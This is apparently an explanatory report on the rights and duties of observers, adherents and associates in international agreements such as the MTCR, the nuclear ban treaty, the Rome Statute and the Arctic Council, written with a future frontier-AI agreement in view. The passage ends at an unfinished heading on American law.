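# Observer, adherent and associate status in international agreements, and their use in an AI agreement

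## Taking part in an agreement without full membership

States can take part in an international agreement without being full members. Estonia applies the export rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement among 35 states that restricts trade in missiles and the technology for making them, but it has no say in setting those rules. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists it as an adherent, along with Cyprus, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Germany was in nearly the opposite position in 2023, when it observed the second meeting of the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Its delegation could speak at the meeting, and told the parties that Germany would not join. Germany is not bound by the treaty's provisions, according to the statement published by the German Mission to the UN.

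Diplomats use the names for these positions loosely. An observer is a state admitted to a body's meetings without a vote and not normally bound by its decisions. An adherent stays outside the body and declares that it will follow the body's rules. An associate is a non-member admitted to the body's continuing work on stated conditions, with limited rights that in some bodies include a part in decisions. All three are partial participants, meaning that they have some of the rights or duties of a full member. A full member has every right the body grants, including the right to vote or to block a decision. The full members who take the decisions form the body's core. Any agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would have to settle which states belong in which position.

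### Parties, signatories and third states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980) defines the basic terms. Under Article 2, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A state becomes a party once it has agreed to be bound and the treaty has entered into force for it. A third state is any state that is not a party, whether it is an active observer or had no involvement in the negotiations.

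A signatory often stands between a party and an observer. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but many require ratification, and until then the signatory is not a party. In the meantime, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is much weaker than an obligation to follow the treaty's rules. An observer that has signed nothing does not have this duty.

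Articles 34 to 36 of the convention cover third states, meaning states that are not party to a treaty. The general rule is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, because a treaty binds its parties on the basis that each of them agreed to it. The convention's preamble lists free consent and the sovereign equality of states among its principles, and equal states have no authority to impose their agreement on a state that did not join it.

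The convention makes it harder for an outsider to acquire an obligation this way than a right. An outsider takes on an obligation only if the parties meant the provision to create one and the outsider accepts it expressly and in writing. An outsider is presumed to assent to a right unless there is some sign to the contrary, but a state that uses the right must comply with any conditions attached to it. A treaty that opened its meetings to non-parties could presumably make confidentiality a condition of attendance, which would bind any observer that attended.

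A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. Article 38 expressly leaves this possibility open. The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law, describes how quickly one government's position can become custom. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed United States rights over the continental shelf off its coast. Other governments made comparable claims, and by 1958 a Geneva convention included the doctrine. Germany was seeking to prevent such a development when it told the 2023 meeting that it did not accept the nuclear ban as customary law either. The German Mission to the UN had also insisted that attending the first meeting as an observer left Germany's legal position unchanged.

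### Treaties and political commitments

The MTCR describes itself as an "informal political understanding". It is not a treaty and imposes no legal obligations, even on its full members, which it calls partners. Partners apply common guidelines to a common list of equipment, software and technology, each through its own national law and at its own discretion. There is no regime-wide procedure for checking whether they do so, although the understanding is that partners abide by all their joint decisions.

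Neither Estonia nor a partner such as Finland has a legal duty to the regime, but Finland, unlike Estonia, sits in the plenary, takes part in the exchange of information and can block decisions.

Mathias Forteau, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on non-legally binding agreements, also cautioned in a first report in 2024 that such agreements may still have legal effects and that international law may apply to them in some respects. For example, applying the MTCR's missile guidelines and list helps a state meet a binding duty under Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which obliges all states to have effective export controls.

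The exact line between a treaty and a non-binding agreement is still under discussion. Under the Vienna Convention's definition, a document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Forteau (2025) addressed the question for the Commission in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, and proposed six draft conclusions, according to the Commission's annual report for that year. In June 2026 the chair of the drafting committee, Fife (2026), presented five draft conclusions for provisional adoption.

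### When a declaration binds the state that makes it

An adherent typically makes a declaration without joining anything. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice considered whether a state can legally bind itself by its own statements alone. Australia had sued France in May 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and never appeared. Between June and October 1974, however, the French president and ministers indicated in a communiqué, at press conferences, on television and before the UN General Assembly that the tests of that summer would be the last above ground.

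Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that the French foreign minister's speech fell far short of an undertaking and that France was still keeping its options open. The court disagreed. It held that a public declaration, spoken or written, becomes a legal undertaking when the state making it intends to bind itself. Other states need not give anything in return, accept the declaration or even react to it. The court read the French statements as a whole, gave most weight to the president's, and found that France had assumed an obligation that it could not reconsider at will. It concluded that Australia had obtained what it wanted, although Australia denied this, and that the dispute therefore no longer had an object.

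The court added that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively. The International Law Commission included this rule in the ten Guiding Principles it drew from the case law in 2006. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific and the speaker has the authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority through their office, and other officials may have it within their own field. The circumstances and the reactions of other states also matter. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements to the Conference on Disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons doubted that these were binding. The Commission remarks that the content of the statements supports those doubts.

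A state that has bound itself in this way may still withdraw, but not arbitrarily. The Commission looks at the declaration's terms on revocation, how far others have relied on the declaration, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

By these tests, an MTCR adherent probably takes on no legal duty. WorldECR's *Ringing the changes* quotes the partners' invitation to other states to notify the regime in writing of their export controls and of their "political commitment" to cover everything on the list, "including any subsequent changes". The word "political" is evidence that an adherent does not intend to be legally bound, and any doubt counts in the adherent's favour. A prime minister who publicly made the same promise without that word might well legally bind the state.

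The clause about later changes is demanding for an outsider because the adherent promises to follow future rules that others will write. The promise is political, not legal, but it lacks two protections that the Vienna Convention gives states with treaty obligations. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. The parties also normally cannot alter a duty that a third state has accepted in writing unless that state agrees.

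### Separate rights and duties

Full membership combines rights and duties that a body can assign separately. The rights are to attend meetings, speak, make proposals, see confidential material, hold office, and vote on or block decisions. The duties are to follow the rules, report on compliance, accept inspection, and pay contributions.

A non-member's right to speak can be limited to certain subjects. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1048th meeting* (1970) reproduces a rule of the International Atomic Energy Agency's General Conference that invited certain non-members to attend and to participate "without vote on matters of direct concern to them". The Commission was discussing the permanent observer missions that non-member states keep at international organisations, and its members disagreed about what observers could do. One member, Castrén, argued that an observer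 represents its state *to* the organisation and not *in* it, so it may negotiate with the organisation but not take part in negotiations inside it. Ushakov thought an observer's functions were almost the same as those of a member's mission. Switzerland, then outside the United Nations, had joined negotiations on a convention in a General Assembly committee in 1968 and 1969, without a vote. Castrén attributed this to Swiss experience of the subject, and another member, Rosenne, pointed out that the delegates had come from Berne and not from the observer mission.

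The MTCR publishes its guidelines and control list, so an adherent can read the rules it follows. But the regime's meetings, deliberations and exchanges of information are strictly confidential, according to a policy brief by SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute. An adherent therefore sees very little of the reasoning behind the rules.

The usual pattern is as follows, with wide variation in the column for associates.

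| | Observer | Adherent | Associate | Full member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rights** | | | | |
| Attend meetings | Yes, by invitation or rule | Seldom, apart from outreach meetings | Yes, in the work it has joined | Yes |
| Speak | Usually, sometimes on limited subjects | Only where invited | Yes, in that work | Yes |
| Make proposals | Depends on the rules | No | Often, in that work | Yes |
| See confidential material | Seldom | Seldom | In part, on conditions | Yes |
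| Hold office | Seldom | No | Seldom | Yes |
| Vote or block | No | No | In some bodies | Yes |
| **Duties** | | | | |
| Follow the rules | Only those of the meeting | Yes, by its own declaration | Those it accepted on entry | Yes |
| Report | No | Sometimes | Depends on its terms | Where the rules require it |
| Accept inspection | No | Only by separate agreement | Depends on its terms | Where the rules require it |
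| Pay | Seldom | Seldom | Often a share | Usually |

The labels are a poor guide to any particular case. The MTCR has no observer category. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, uses "adherent" in its texts for both members and non-members that apply an instrument, and it has several grades of partnership below membership.

Being a party does not guarantee a vote either, because what a status involves depends on the rules of the body that grants it. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) compares the voting clauses of several dozen agreements. Under the Antarctic Treaty, amendments need the unanimous agreement of the parties entitled to take part in its regular meetings, and the other parties have no say. The Marrakesh Treaty concerns access to published works for blind people. It applies to the member states of the European Union, but they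 attend its assembly as observers because the EU ratified the treaty on their behalf and casts a single vote.

### Majority voting and consensus

The influence of a vote depends on the body's decision rules. Most of the agreements that Schouten and colleagues compared give each member one vote. The World Health Organization's assembly decides ordinary questions by a simple majority and important ones, such as adopting a convention, by two thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so if 100 states are present and 30 abstain, 47 votes are enough to carry an important question. The Vienna Convention requires the same two-thirds majority to adopt the text of a treaty at an international conference, unless the states there choose another rule by that same majority. Adopting the text does not make any state a party, so a state that loses the vote can still stay out of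 the treaty.

Some treaties give certain states more say than others. An amendment to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that is a party and every party that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency at the time.

Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no full member objects, so each new full member adds a potential veto, while an observer or adherent does not. Consensus is somewhat easier to reach than a unanimous vote in favour, because there is usually no vote and a state that dislikes a proposal but can accept it stays silent. The MTCR takes all its decisions by consensus, including decisions on new members. Russia and Ukraine are both partners, and SIPRI found that Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 had made agreement even harder. It suggested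 that the partners explore qualified majority voting for a limited set of decisions.

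## What observers may do and how much they influence

Bodies differ widely in what they let observers do beyond attending meetings. In some, observers speak, circulate drafts and sit in negotiating groups, while in one scientific committee on Pacific tuna they may only ask technical questions at the end of each day. Treaties usually cover who may attend in a sentence or two. The details are in the rules of procedure, which the parties can change without amending the treaty.

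### Who may attend

Article 16(2) of the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) lets any party to its parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, observe the agreement's meetings. Such a state does not need an invitation, and the article gives the agreement's parties no way to object. However, only the agreement's parties take decisions under it, and under Article 16(3) only they sit on its bureau, the group of officers that organises the meetings. The United States moved into this position in January 2026, when its second withdrawal from the agreement took effect while it was still a party to the convention. Campaign groups and other outside bodies may also attend, unless a third of the parties present object.

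The Rome Statute (1998), which created the International Criminal Court, sets a different threshold for observers. Under Article 112(1), states that signed either the statute or the Final Act may observe the Assembly of States Parties. The Final Act is the formal record of the conference that drafted the statute, and signing it does not commit a state to joining the court. The United States voted against the statute in 1998, signed it in 2000 and announced in 2002 that it did not intend to ratify it, yet it kept the right to observe. The Assembly's president can also invite a state that signed neither document, if the Assembly approves.

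The World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco control convention has different rules for admitting states and organisations as observers. Rule 29 of its conference's rules of procedure admits practically any state that is not a party, according to WHO FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties*. Organisations, which fall under Rules 30 and 31, must apply at least 90 days before a session, and the parties decide whether to admit them. In deciding, the parties must take account of Article 5.3 of the convention, which obliges them to protect health policy from the interests of the tobacco industry.

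The parties have used that power. According to an email about the first day of the October 2014 conference (Koddermann, 2014), they admitted two anti-smoking groups, the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. They deferred the application of the East African Community, an organisation of governments, because some parties feared that it might be a proxy for the industry. No party spoke in favour of admitting the police organisation INTERPOL.

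The conference of the UN convention against transnational organised crime instead admits relevant intergovernmental organisations by default. Under rule 16, as published by UNODC (the UN Office on Drugs and Crime), UN bodies and organisations with a standing invitation from the General Assembly have a right to attend once they have given notice. Any other relevant intergovernmental organisation applies to the bureau and becomes an observer unless the conference decides otherwise. Separate rules cover states that are not parties.

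How open a body is depends heavily on how many members it takes to keep an applicant out. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a non-party state takes part at the president's invitation unless at least a third of the parties present object (Monagle 2011, *Observer Status and Access to Documents*). On the North Pacific tuna committee mentioned above, a single member can veto an application without giving a reason. *Transparency and Observer Participation in International Agreements* (Wold and Mering 2016) compared the rules of 14 environmental, fisheries and scientific bodies and concluded that this committee's restrictions were mostly out of line with current practice.

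### Speaking, papers and closed meetings

Article 16(2) of the Paris Agreement lets observers "participate" in the proceedings, and Article 112(1) of the Rome Statute says only that states may be observers. Neither article mentions papers or closed meetings. In practice, the United States has addressed the International Criminal Court's Assembly and circulated draft text at one of its conferences.

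Under Rule 16 of the crime conference, an organisation with observer status may attend plenary meetings, make statements when the president invites it to, receive the documents, and submit its views in writing. The rule gives it no right to attend smaller working meetings. Observers also have no part in adopting decisions, "whether by consensus or by vote". Because this includes consensus, an observer cannot block a proposal by objecting to it.

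At the World Intellectual Property Organization, observers may speak if the chair invites them, but they may not submit proposals, amendments or motions. Monagle adds that they generally speak only after every member that wants to speak has done so. The organisation publishes its official documents, including negotiating texts, so observers can follow what the members are discussing.

The tobacco conference gives non-party states good access to documents and debates. GSTHR's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2025), an explainer from a project that promotes safer nicotine products, lists the United States, Argentina and Switzerland among the signatories that can speak in discussions as observers. The secretariat sends the provisional agenda and other papers to parties and invited observers. WHO FCTC's *Amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2024)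 lengthened the notice for these papers from 60 days to 75.

The parties can still meet alone. Anyone may attend the conference's public meetings. Its open meetings admit non-party states, organisations with observer status and, since 2024, accredited media unless the parties decide otherwise. Restricted meetings are only for parties and essential secretariat staff. WHO's *Decisions and Ancillary Documents* (2007) confines these to "a specific purpose" and "exceptional circumstances". A non-party state can therefore hear most of the debate, but it has no right to stay when the parties decide that a subject is too sensitive.

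Negotiators sometimes give observers more access than the rules require. During the talks on the Nagoya Protocol, which covers access to genetic resources, governments often worked in a smaller group that included eight observers, two each from indigenous and local communities, industry, research and civil society. By contrast, some Pacific island governments suggested charging observers $10,000 to attend the annual meeting of the region's tuna commission. The equivalent commission for the Atlantic had already dropped a $2,000 fee as inequitable, according to Wold and Mering.

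### The European Union at the UN General Assembly

The European Union is hard to fit into any definition of an observer. Only states can be members of the United Nations, so the EU is an observer in the General Assembly, but it has nearly every right there except a vote. Most of these rights come from Resolution 65/276, which the Assembly adopted in May 2011 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. EU representatives may speak early in a debate, alongside those of other major groups, and may take part in the annual general debate. They may also circulate documents directly, reply to remarks about the EU's positions, and present proposals and amendments orally.

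The limits on the EU in the UN General Assembly all concern decisions. The EU may not vote, co-sponsor draft resolutions or put forward candidates, and its proposals come to a vote only if a member state asks for one. In May 2024 the Assembly gave Palestine more rights than this. Palestine may now co-sponsor proposals and sit among the members in alphabetical order, but it still may not vote. A definition that required observers to stay silent or make no proposals would exclude both the EU and Palestine. Neither takes part in decisions, and they share that feature with a silent observer at a tobacco conference.

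However, the EU's influence in the Assembly is poor evidence of how much influence an observer seat gives. Its 27 member states each have a vote, and they usually agree on a position beforehand. Before 2011, the country holding the EU's rotating presidency presented that position for them. The resolution gave the EU its own speaker, but its member states were already voting in the Assembly.

The same difficulty arises with any powerful observer. A large state can affect a treaty without attending the negotiations, by pressing its allies, by threatening not to cooperate, or because the rules would achieve little without it. A result can be credited to observer status only if there is some sign that the state would have done worse by not attending.

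### Non-party states at Kampala

The Rome Statute listed aggression among the court's crimes in 1998, but governments could not agree on a definition or on the conditions for prosecuting it. A special working group worked on both questions from 2003 to 2009. Non-party states could take part on the same terms as parties, and China and Russia did. The United States stayed away from the group and returned to the Assembly, as an observer, only in November 2009. By then the group had agreed on a definition, and the review conference due to adopt it, in Kampala, Uganda, was about six months away.

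At the conference in May and June 2010, the American delegation argued that the definition was too vague and might deter states from using force to stop atrocities. The parties would not reopen it, but they agreed to attach seven "understandings" on how to interpret the amendments. Several of the understandings drew on American drafts. One provides that neither the character, the gravity nor the scale of an act is enough by itself to make it a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, as the definition requires. Another clarifies that the amendments do not give national courts a right or a duty to try another state's acts of aggression. The Americans also proposed an exemption for force used to prevent genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but it won too little support.

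Non-party states gained much more from the rules on jurisdiction. For crimes other than aggression, the court can prosecute a non-party's nationals for what they do on a party's territory. But under Article 15 bis(5), it has no jurisdiction over aggression by a non-party's nationals or on a non-party's territory unless the Security Council refers the situation. Russia is not a party, so the court could not charge Russian leaders with aggression over the invasion of Ukraine. The parties reviewed the amendments at a special session in July 2025 and left the exclusion in place.

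The understandings are the part of this outcome that most plausibly depended on attendance, since an absent government could hardly have drafted them or bargained over their wording. They were a modest gain, because the definition did not change. The United States might have achieved more by joining the working group, where it could have argued over the definition before the other states settled it.

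The exclusion from jurisdiction is harder to attribute to any state's presence as an observer. It applies equally to every non-party, including any that sent nobody to Kampala. The court has no police force and depends on governments to arrest suspects and hand over evidence, so its members had reason to avoid a confrontation with the largest military powers whether or not those powers attended.

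Even powerful states that attended the negotiations did not always get what they wanted. The five permanent members of the Security Council wanted the Council alone to decide when an aggression case could go ahead. Britain and France were parties and could have withheld consensus, while the United States, Russia and China were observers. The rule instead allows the prosecutor to proceed with the authorisation of the court's pre-trial judges if the Council has made no finding of aggression within six months.

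### The United States and the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds and grain. It is a protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States signed in 1993 but never ratified. Only parties to the convention can join the protocol, so the United States took part in the negotiations as an observer.

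The United States negotiated the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety through the Miami Group, an alliance with five other agricultural exporters: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and Uruguay. In February 1999, at what was meant to be the final meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, the group rejected a compromise text that most other delegations were prepared to accept, and the talks ended without agreement. When they resumed, spokespeople for five negotiating blocs did most of the bargaining, with Canada speaking for the Miami Group. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal in January 2000.

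The exporters got much of what they wanted on bulk commodities. An exporter of modified seeds for planting needs the importing country's informed agreement before the first shipment, but modified grain for food, animal feed or processing is exempt from that procedure. Governments instead post their decisions about such crops to a shared database, and shipments carry a notice that they "may contain" modified organisms. The group gave way on other points. Importing countries may restrict a product even when the scientific evidence is uncertain, and the exporters failed to secure a clause making the protocol clearly subordinate to trade law.

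The United States had no formal means of stopping the text, but its five allies did, because they were parties to the convention and the negotiators were working by consensus. The allies also exported crops, so they had their own reasons to resist controls on grain. The United States had roughly 70 percent of the world's area of genetically modified crops in 1999, and a protocol that ignored American exporters would have missed much of the trade it was meant to regulate.

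The observer seat probably still helped, because it let American officials follow each draft, supply arguments and coordinate with their allies during the sessions. But they could have done much of this by telephone, and it is hard to identify a clause that exists because the United States attended. The case does show that a state without a vote can be central to a negotiation when states with votes share its interests. The United States has never joined the protocol, and neither have Canada, Australia or Argentina.

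### NATO members and the nuclear weapons ban treaty

No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and NATO, whose members rely on nuclear deterrence, opposes it. The treaty is still unusually open to non-parties. Under Article 8(5), they "shall be invited" to its meetings as observers, so the parties cannot choose which ones to invite. Observers may make statements and submit working papers (Parsa, 2026, *Why Iran Should Attend the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*), but they have no formal role in shaping the final document.

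Observer states also help pay for the meetings they attend. Article 9 divides the cost of each meeting among the parties and observer states present, using an adjusted version of the scale that sets contributions to the UN budget. A rich observer can therefore owe more than most parties. When Germany observed the meetings of 2022 and 2023, its share on the UN scale was several times that of any party to the treaty.

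| Meeting | Parties attending | Observer states | NATO members observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, June 2022 | 49 | 34 | Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Norway |
| New York, November–December 2023 | 59 | 35 | Belgium, Germany, Norway |
| New York, March 2025 | 55 | 31 | Albania, on the first day only |

Observer attendance fell only slightly in 2025, although the best-known NATO observers no longer came. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a NATO diplomat who told a Hiroshima newspaper that the allies had consulted each other and decided to skip the meeting. Japan also stayed away, despite strong domestic pressure to attend after an organisation of atomic bomb survivors won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize.

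The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The conference's president, the South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, had encouraged non-parties, including nuclear-armed states, to attend and had stressed the importance of Japan's presence. Japan's foreign minister announced on 24 November that Japan would not attend even as an observer, according to Asagiri's *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review as Its Non-Nuclear Principles Come Under Scrutiny* (2026).

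Norway was also absent from the opening. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, had told parliament in October that being present where states discuss disarmament had value. He explained that he had sent no observers in 2025 because of heightened threats and the need for NATO unity. In late November he said attendance was still undecided and pointed to Russia's nuclear threats in its war against Ukraine. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) notes that Norway had made clear in its 2023 statement that attending was not a step towards joining, much as Germany did.

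A rough comparison of meetings with and without NATO observers suggests that the observers did not soften the text on nuclear deterrence, the issue that mattered most to NATO governments. In 2022, with four NATO members observing, the parties adopted a declaration that condemned the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence doctrines". In December 2026, with none observing, they again challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Attending did not noticeably change the observers' views either, since Germany and Norway remained as committed to nuclear deterrence as before.

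Observers may matter more as donors. The review conference adopted its declaration and nine decisions by consensus and agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing, but it put off creating an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). A report prepared for the conference had proposed funding it through voluntary contributions. Few of the treaty's parties are rich, and a government that takes part in the discussions seems more likely to donate than one that avoids them, though this is a guess because the fund doesn't exist yet.

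### The Arctic Council's limits on observers

The Arctic Council, a forum founded in 1996, has eight member states with territory in the Arctic, which make decisions by consensus. Six indigenous peoples' organisations are "permanent participants". They cannot block a decision, but the members must consult them fully. Observers rank below both groups. They include 13 non-Arctic states, among them Britain, France and Germany. China, India, Japan and South Korea became observers in 2013.

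An applicant for observer status in the Arctic Council must recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty and jurisdiction in the region, accept that the law of the sea applies to the Arctic Ocean, and respect the interests and traditions of indigenous peoples. Any one of the eight members can block an admission. The EU applied in 2008 but has never received formal observer status, because first Canada and later Russia blocked it, though its representatives attend meetings. The members review each observer periodically and can suspend one whose conduct conflicts with the council's founding declaration.

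Under the Arctic Council's rules of procedure, observers are meant to work mainly through the working groups, where scientists and officials prepare studies on subjects such as pollution and shipping. There they may submit documents and, at the chair's discretion, speak after the member states and permanent participants. At the ministerial meetings, where ministers take the main decisions, observers may submit written statements. They must propose projects through a member state or permanent participant. An observer may not put more money into a project than the Arctic states do, unless the states' senior officials agree to an exception.

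The cap on funding limits the influence that observers can gain through money, which voting rules do not restrict. China or Germany could easily pay for more Arctic research than Iceland can. Without a limit, a wealthy observer could decide which subjects the working groups studied, and so which problems reached the ministers.

These rules seem to have kept decisions with the eight members. Only they are parties to the three binding agreements they negotiated under the council's auspices, on search and rescue (2011), oil spills (2013) and scientific cooperation (2017). When seven of them suspended their participation in March 2022 over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the council's work stopped, and the observers had no power to restart it.

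Outsiders gain bargaining power when an agreement cannot work without their consent, as happened with fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Much of that ocean lies beyond any state's jurisdiction, so a ban by the five coastal states alone would have left foreign fleets free to fish there. The coastal states therefore negotiated outside the Arctic Council with Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and in 2018 all ten signed an agreement to keep commercial fishing out for at least 16 years. China, Japan and South Korea, which were observers in the council throughout, joined the fishing agreement as equal parties.

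### The case for observer seats and the case against

Observers can bring information that governments lack. Wold and Mering describe how non-governmental observers document the illegal killing of elephants for the parties to the convention on trade in endangered species, and how such groups showed that early controls on hazardous waste shipments did not work. Developing countries that cannot afford their own research may gain the most. Observer groups have biases, but the scholar Kal Raustiala, cited by Wold and Mering, points out that governments generally know these biases and can discount them.

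Observers also scrutinize members. In 2015 Greenpeace found a vessel fishing without registration in the area that the western Pacific tuna commission manages. A European wildlife convention lets non-governmental groups file complaints about breaches. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) requires regional fisheries bodies to let such groups take part in meetings.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns campaign groups and scientists, and it applies only partly to states. A government with an observer seat may know a great deal about its own industry or armed forces, but it may prefer not to draw attention to another government's failings. Attendance figures do not measure influence either. More than half of the nearly 100,000 participants at the first 15 UN climate conferences were observers, including UN staff and non-governmental groups.

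A stronger argument for states to observe is that their officials learn how the rules work, who the other negotiators are and where they might compromise. In a guide that Parsa quotes, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons argues that observers can raise "questions and concerns" directly with the parties and help shape debates on how to apply the treaty. Campaigners also hope that some observers will eventually join. The American experience in Kampala supports the more modest claim that a state that misses the early discussions has trouble reopening them later.

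The main objection is that an observer can argue for weaker rules that its competitors will have to follow, and then decline to follow them itself. The Cartagena negotiations came close to this, although the American position prevailed largely through allies that could have joined the protocol and mostly did not. A full member that argues for a loophole is at least bound by the resulting treaty.

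Observers can also pass on what they hear. This concern arose at the tobacco conference in 2014, when Australia proposed screening members of the public before giving them badges. A state with a large tobacco industry could help cigarette companies as much as a lobbyist in the public seats could. Restricting meetings reduces the risk, but if parties do it too often, they lose the information and scrutiny they admitted observers to provide.

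Some bodies impose conditions on observers. The nuclear ban treaty charges them a share of the costs, the Arctic Council requires them to accept its members' jurisdiction, and the tobacco conference can review a non-governmental group's accreditation at any regular session. None of these conditions requires an observer state to follow the rules the parties adopt.

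## Adherents to the Missile Technology Control Regime

Adherents to the MTCR promise to follow its rules, which observers elsewhere do not have to do, yet they get less access than most observers. The regime has no observer category, so adherence is the only formal link open to a state that has not joined.

### The Guidelines and the Annex

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1992 the partners widened its scope to include missiles for chemical and biological weapons. According to the MTCR's website, the rules are in two documents. The Guidelines describe how a government should decide whether to allow an export. The Annex lists the equipment, software and technology that need a licence.

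Category I of the Annex covers complete rockets and drones, including space launchers and cruise missiles, that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets, and the facilities for producing them. Governments are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of these items, whatever the buyer wants them for, and to license them only on rare occasions. The Guidelines' only absolute prohibition is on exporting the production facilities.

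Category II contains less sensitive components, many of which have civilian uses, and complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. Governments decide case by case whether to allow these exports, but the presumption of denial applies if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use an item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Since 2003, partners have also needed "catch-all" controls on unlisted goods that a buyer may intend for missiles to deliver such weapons.

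The partners coordinate their national licensing decisions by exchanging information on licensing and on shipments of concern, at the annual plenary and at regular meetings in Paris. Under their "no-undercut" policy, once a partner has refused to export an item and notified the others, they must consult it before considering the same sale. Adherents take part in neither arrangement. If Finland, a partner, refused to sell a rocket component to a suspicious buyer, Kazakhstan, an adherent, could license the same sale a week later without knowing about the refusal.

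### What adherents promise and what they receive

A state becomes an adherent by writing to the French foreign ministry, which distributes the regime's documents because the MTCR has no secretariat. The terms have become slightly stricter. The MTCR's public statement *31st Plenary Meeting, Dublin, Ireland, October 18-20, 2017* (2017) asked only for a political commitment to present and future rules. The MTCR's *32nd Plenary Meeting, Auckland, New Zealand, October 7-11, 2019* (2019) also asked states to report that they had established controls consistent with the Guidelines and the Annex. The partners announced no review of those controls.

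Joining the regime is much harder. The partners consider whether an applicant enforces its export controls effectively and has shown a lasting commitment to non-proliferation. Teams from four partner states visit its capital, and every partner must agree to admit it. Kazakhstan was among the states that hoped to join but were not admitted in 2004, and its foreign ministry still called joining a priority in 2009. Kazakhstan became the regime's third formal adherent at the Dublin plenary in 2017, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Cyprus followed after October 2022, when an anniversary message from the MTCR listed only three adherents.

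Adherents receive some information that the regime does not publish, but the partners choose what to share. In Vienna in December 2016, the regime's chair, Ham Sang-wook of South Korea, told representatives of Estonia and Latvia about the outcome of that year's plenary, gave them the latest Annex and passed on some presentations by licensing and enforcement experts (Murphy, 2017). The chair of the experts' meeting had selected the presentations, and the partners that gave them had agreed to their release.

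Sargison, New Zealand's coordinator for the regime, says in the presentation *Missile Technology Control Regime* (2020) that adherents may also attend some meetings, but does not specify which. In November 2021, officials from seven partner states, including Russia and the United States, visited Kazakhstan and heard about its export controls and space programme (Kazinform, *Kazakhstan stands for strengthening multilateral non-proliferation regimes*, 2021).

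Much of this contact is also available to states that have promised nothing. Fifteen non-member countries took part in a technical outreach meeting in 2009, where the partners explained recent changes to the Annex and their effect on licensing. The partners held similar meetings in 2014, 2016 and 2018. MTCR delegations also briefed Pakistan in 2017 and 2018, although the regime's members have tried to keep supplies from its missile programme. Formal adherence therefore seems to add little beyond the selected presentations and the public recognition.

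### Three meanings of "adherent"

Governments and analysts use the word "adherent" in three senses. Some adherents are states that have declared that they will apply the Guidelines. Others have notified the regime and appear on its list. The MTCR's leaflet for non-members, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, calls the second group "formal adherent states" and separately encourages all countries to consider adhering unilaterally. The third sense comes from American law and includes the regime's full members.

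| Meaning | How a state qualifies | States |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared adherent | It announces that it will apply the rules | China, Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia |
| Adherent recognised by the regime | It notifies the point of contact in writing, and the regime lists it | Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia |
| "MTCR adherent" in US law | It participates in the regime, or applies the rules under an international understanding to which the United States is a party | The 35 partners and any state with a qualifying understanding |

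The self-declared group is based on NTI's profile, which describes the adherence of Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as less formal and separately states that China has agreed to apply the Guidelines.

American law defines "MTCR adherent" in section 2797c of title 22 of the U.S. Code, printed with *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*. The definition includes Finland, which the regime itself calls a partner. It does not clearly cover Estonia, because Estonia's letter to the French foreign ministry is not obviously an understanding with the United States. China has made its promises directly to the United States, but American governments have continued to penalise Chinese companies for missile exports.

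### How American law rewards adherence

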